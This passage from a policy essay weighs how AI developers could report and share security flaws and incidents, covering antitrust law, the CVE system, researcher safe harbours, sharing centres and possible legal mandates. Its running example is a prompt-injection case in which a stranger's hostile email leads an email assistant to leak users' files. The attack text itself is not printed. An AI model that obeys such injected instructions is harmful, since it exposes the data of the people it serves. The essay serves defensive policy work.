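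This worry became more concrete in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

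The lawsuit is about slowing development, which could affect what customers can buy. That is very different from telling a competitor that a certain email makes assistants leak files. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted such sharing from antitrust law, within limits. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains that the act also protects companies from liability for specified monitoring and sharing.

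The hostile email would probably count as threat information under that law, but a report that a model invents legal cases probably wouldn't. Developers therefore have less protection when they share safety problems than when they share security problems.

More immediately, the law is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress has let it lapse and renewed it for short periods since its original ten-year term ended in 2025. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked in November for another ten years. The House version of the annual defence bill includes that extension, but the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, wants restrictions on the cybersecurity agency CISA in return for a long extension.

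If the law expired, a cautious lawyer might tell engineers to stop sharing until Congress renewed it, even though sharing wouldn't automatically become illegal. Competition law is a much weaker reason for not publishing a record, because a developer can post a public notice without any agreement with its rivals.

### Flaws that nobody has repaired

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a company can fix a flaw before publication, but Bieringer and colleagues point out that this may not be possible for AI. Publishing the stranger's email could help attackers for months, and the same message might work against other companies' assistants.

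They propose "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches. Developers could use each batch to improve their next models, and would have some time before publication to limit access or add other defences. The disadvantage is the delay. If the next batch was three months away, the law firm could go on using a vulnerable assistant until then.

The solution is to warn customers before publishing the attack. A notice could tell them to turn off outgoing attachments without including the hostile email. The developer could give the email to affected companies and a trusted tester, and publish it once the risk had fallen. Some determined attackers would work out the method from the notice, but customers would have a chance to protect themselves.

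### Small developers and fast-changing systems

Many of the 96 vendors with no reporting channel may be young companies with little or no security staff. Piao and colleagues recommend that they at least publish an email address, which takes almost no work, although reading the messages takes more. Bieringer and colleagues expect AI to produce many more security incidents than ordinary software, because an attack can succeed or fail on each query. They contrast this with ordinary vulnerability handling, which can require engineers, lawyers, security staff and communications staff to work together on one case.

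Their own proposal calls for reports that are easy to file but contain more information than CVE records. These goals conflict unless software supplies most of the details. The email assistant could attach its version, settings and session number whenever a user clicked "report a problem". An engineer would still have to read the report and run the test, which is a serious burden for a company with six employees.

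AI products also change quickly. Gekker and colleagues warn that a vulnerability discovered today may be irrelevant within months. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes to disclosure policies at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025. One company, Nubank, described its exclusion of products based on language models as temporary.

Rapid change is a reason to share records sooner, though, rather than wait for a perfect format. A record of what the assistant did on 3 March will still be true after the developer replaces the model. It only needs a date and version numbers for the product and the taxonomy.

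### What a better format could fix

| Obstacle | What a format could do | What would still need law or money |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Separate public fields from restricted ones | Someone trusted to hold the restricted information |
| Shared flaws | Link the records of products built on one model | Contracts or rules on who repairs the flaw and warns customers |
| Lawsuits | Very little | Legal protection for reports |
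| Competition law | Leave out prices, release dates and other business plans | A lasting exemption or official guidance |
| Unrepaired flaws | Hold back attack details until an agreed date | People to coordinate that date across companies |
| Small developers | Fill in most fields automatically | Staff to read and test reports |
| Fast-changing systems | Add dates and versions to every entry | Little beyond routine upkeep |

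A format alone could mostly remove only one of the obstacles in the table, rapid change. Designing a form is much easier than changing liability law or paying for a team to read the reports, which may explain why new forms keep appearing but none has become standard.

### Whether to extend CVE or start again

Bieringer and colleagues argue that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". A CVE record is useful partly because people learn from it that a particular product has a vulnerability. But almost every model is vulnerable to some known type of attack, so another record confirming this adds little. They want reports to focus on which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, how they do it, and whether the same attack would work elsewhere.

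They don't think general AI incident reporting can fill the gap either. The OECD framework has no field for the attacker's abilities, and a system built around harm misses vulnerabilities that haven't hurt anyone yet. They expect AI agents to make this harder, because a report would also need to describe the agent's tools and environment.

Others would extend existing systems. Gekker and colleagues recommend adding AI to established security frameworks, such as MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, instead of creating parallel taxonomies. The CVE Program has been writing guidance on which AI flaws should get identifiers. For supporters of this approach, the main advantage is that thousands of companies already have staff and software to handle CVE records. Backers of a completely new system would have to persuade those companies to start again.

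The two camps overlap more than "doomed to fail" suggests. McGregor co-wrote Bieringer's paper, yet advises governments to copy existing security practices. Nicole Nichols of the security company Palo Alto Networks co-wrote both Bieringer's paper and *AI Security Priorities*. Bieringer and colleagues also want to reuse version identifiers, component inventories and model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its intended use.

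Some of their own evidence favours extending CVE. They found reproducible incidents in three databases, two of which were linked to CVE and had more than 1,500 entries each. One of those two mainly covers conventional security flaws, so this doesn't prove that CVE can handle prompt injection well. But Microsoft has already given a CVE identifier to a Copilot flaw very like the salary leak, which suggests that the approach can work.

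Bieringer and colleagues have a stronger argument when an attack works on many models or when no single product is clearly at fault for an incident. The sensible compromise is to use CVE for flaws in named products and keep separate, more detailed incident records that cite the CVE identifier when there is one. The email assistant would then have a short public entry for its flaw and a longer, partly restricted record of what happened on the morning of the leak.

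### Protecting researchers

Outside researchers can supply evidence that a developer would rather not publish, but they risk being sued. Many disclosure policies therefore include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. Overall, only about one in five of the 264 vendors offered one.

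One company's safe harbour can't bind a prosecutor, or another company whose model the product uses. The rules can also be vague. One policy prohibited any action that "could potentially harm our LLM systems", which might reasonably leave a researcher unsure whether they could send the assistant 299 hostile emails. Other policies told researchers to obey all applicable laws without specifying which laws applied.

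A law protecting good-faith testing would be stronger, especially if it covered safety problems as well as security flaws. It would be fairly cheap and would help people check whether an attack still works, but it wouldn't give them the developer's logs, so the employee still couldn't find out who else's files had leaked.

### A trusted sharing centre

Finance, energy and several other industries each have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, through which companies warn one another about attacks. *AI Security Priorities* recommends something similar for AI. The experts behind its rankings placed information and incident sharing second in importance, after a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. A standard taxonomy came ninth in cost-effectiveness and didn't make the top ten for importance, which suggests they thought trusted channels mattered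 more than common terms.

The ranking is a useful summary of informed opinion, but it comes from a small group, and a few different participants could have changed the order. Fourteen people scored the priorities at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be.

The paper also declares commercial interests. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop, so their interests could have affected the research as well as the wording. The disclosure lists red-teaming, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships as recommendations that could bring Irregular business. It doesn't list incident sharing, so the conflict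 seems less direct there. RAND, the research organisation where several other authors work, gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and had them check for bias.

The US government has planned an AI version of an ISAC since the summer of 2025, but it doesn't appear to have launched publicly. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen called the plan "a pre-decisional memo" and didn't know when the centre would open, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still deciding how to divide leadership between government and industry and how to avoid duplicating private groups. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the administration's approach depends heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the 2015 law makes possible, so the centre could lose its legal basis around the time it opens.

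The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* required the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and organise repairs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. In July the White House said it would bring AI developers together with providers of essential services for this purpose, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The clearinghouse is for flaws that AI finds in other software. It could help a hospital whose database has a bug, but it wasn't designed to collect evidence about AI assistants that leak information.

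President Trump's AI task force might address more of these issues. At a meeting on 12 November, it discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information, according to EconoTimes, citing Reuters. It also discussed how to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks without fearing legal consequences, but it adopted no rule. CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Its absence could make it harder to work with operators of essential services, experts say in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026).

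In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Gekker and colleagues credit the Forum with some coordination, but see gaps in who takes part, how deeply it covers security, and how well it supports sharing during an incident. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates why membership matters, because Hugging Face wasn't a frontier developer but needed to exchange information with one quickly.

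A sharing centre would mostly benefit its members. It could tell ten companies about the hostile email within a day, which might prevent nine more leaks. The law firm and the employee would learn nothing unless the centre also published advisories. But companies may share more freely if the centre doesn't publish them.

### An independent body that holds evidence

Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent organisation that would receive reports of weaknesses, vulnerabilities and incidents from everyone. It could hold a developer's confidential data, confirm that a substitute model had the same flaw, and publish the result without naming the source. Researchers could apply for restricted access to the unpublished material.

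For checking claims, this is more promising than a members-only group. The email developer could deposit its logs, and the organisation could tell the public whether they showed any other leaks without releasing anyone's mail. But it would have to name the product. If it always hid the developer's identity, as Bieringer and colleagues suggest for some cases, engineers would learn about the flaw but a buyer couldn't use the finding.

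Independence is expensive to maintain. Bieringer and colleagues are wary of a national government agency because the CVE Program nearly lost its US funding in 2025. They considered insurers, which have a legitimate interest in the data, but prefer an organisation with no stake in it. They don't say who would fund that organisation. Fees from developers would be the obvious source, but would give it a reason to keep developers happy.

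Such a collection would also attract attackers, since it would contain details of unfixed flaws in many products. An organisation without legal powers would receive only what developers chose to send, so it couldn't guarantee that the email assistant's logs were complete.

### Requirements from buyers and lawmakers

Large customers could act without waiting for Congress. If a dozen big banks refused to buy an AI assistant unless its developer reported flaws in a common format, most developers would probably comply. The law firm alone has much less influence, and the US government has recently given each agency more freedom to ask for different documents. Buyers could also burden small developers by demanding a long form that they have no one to fill in. Buyers could avoid much of this by requiring only a few fields, such as the affected versions, the underlying model, and the results of the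 same test before and after a repair.

Purchasing rules don't cover products that people use for free, and a contract may keep a developer's answers confidential. A law can cover everyone, and it can require developers to preserve evidence even if no customer has asked for it. But companies tend to supply little more than the law requires. Existing state laws accept a short statement from the developer, and none requires a common identifier.

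McGregor expects strong opposition to any law that increases powerful companies' liability. H.R. 9333, the bill on AI flaw reporting, relies on a voluntary programme instead. That would suit developers already willing to report, but the 96 vendors without even a contact address could ignore it.

A narrow mandate could be the best first step. It could require every developer above a certain size to accept reports, keep the relevant logs for a year, and publish an identifier and repair status for any flaw that exposed customers' data. In return, the law could stop claimants from using the report itself as an admission of fault. The email developer would then have to specify which flaw it had fixed and keep the logs that could disprove its claim.
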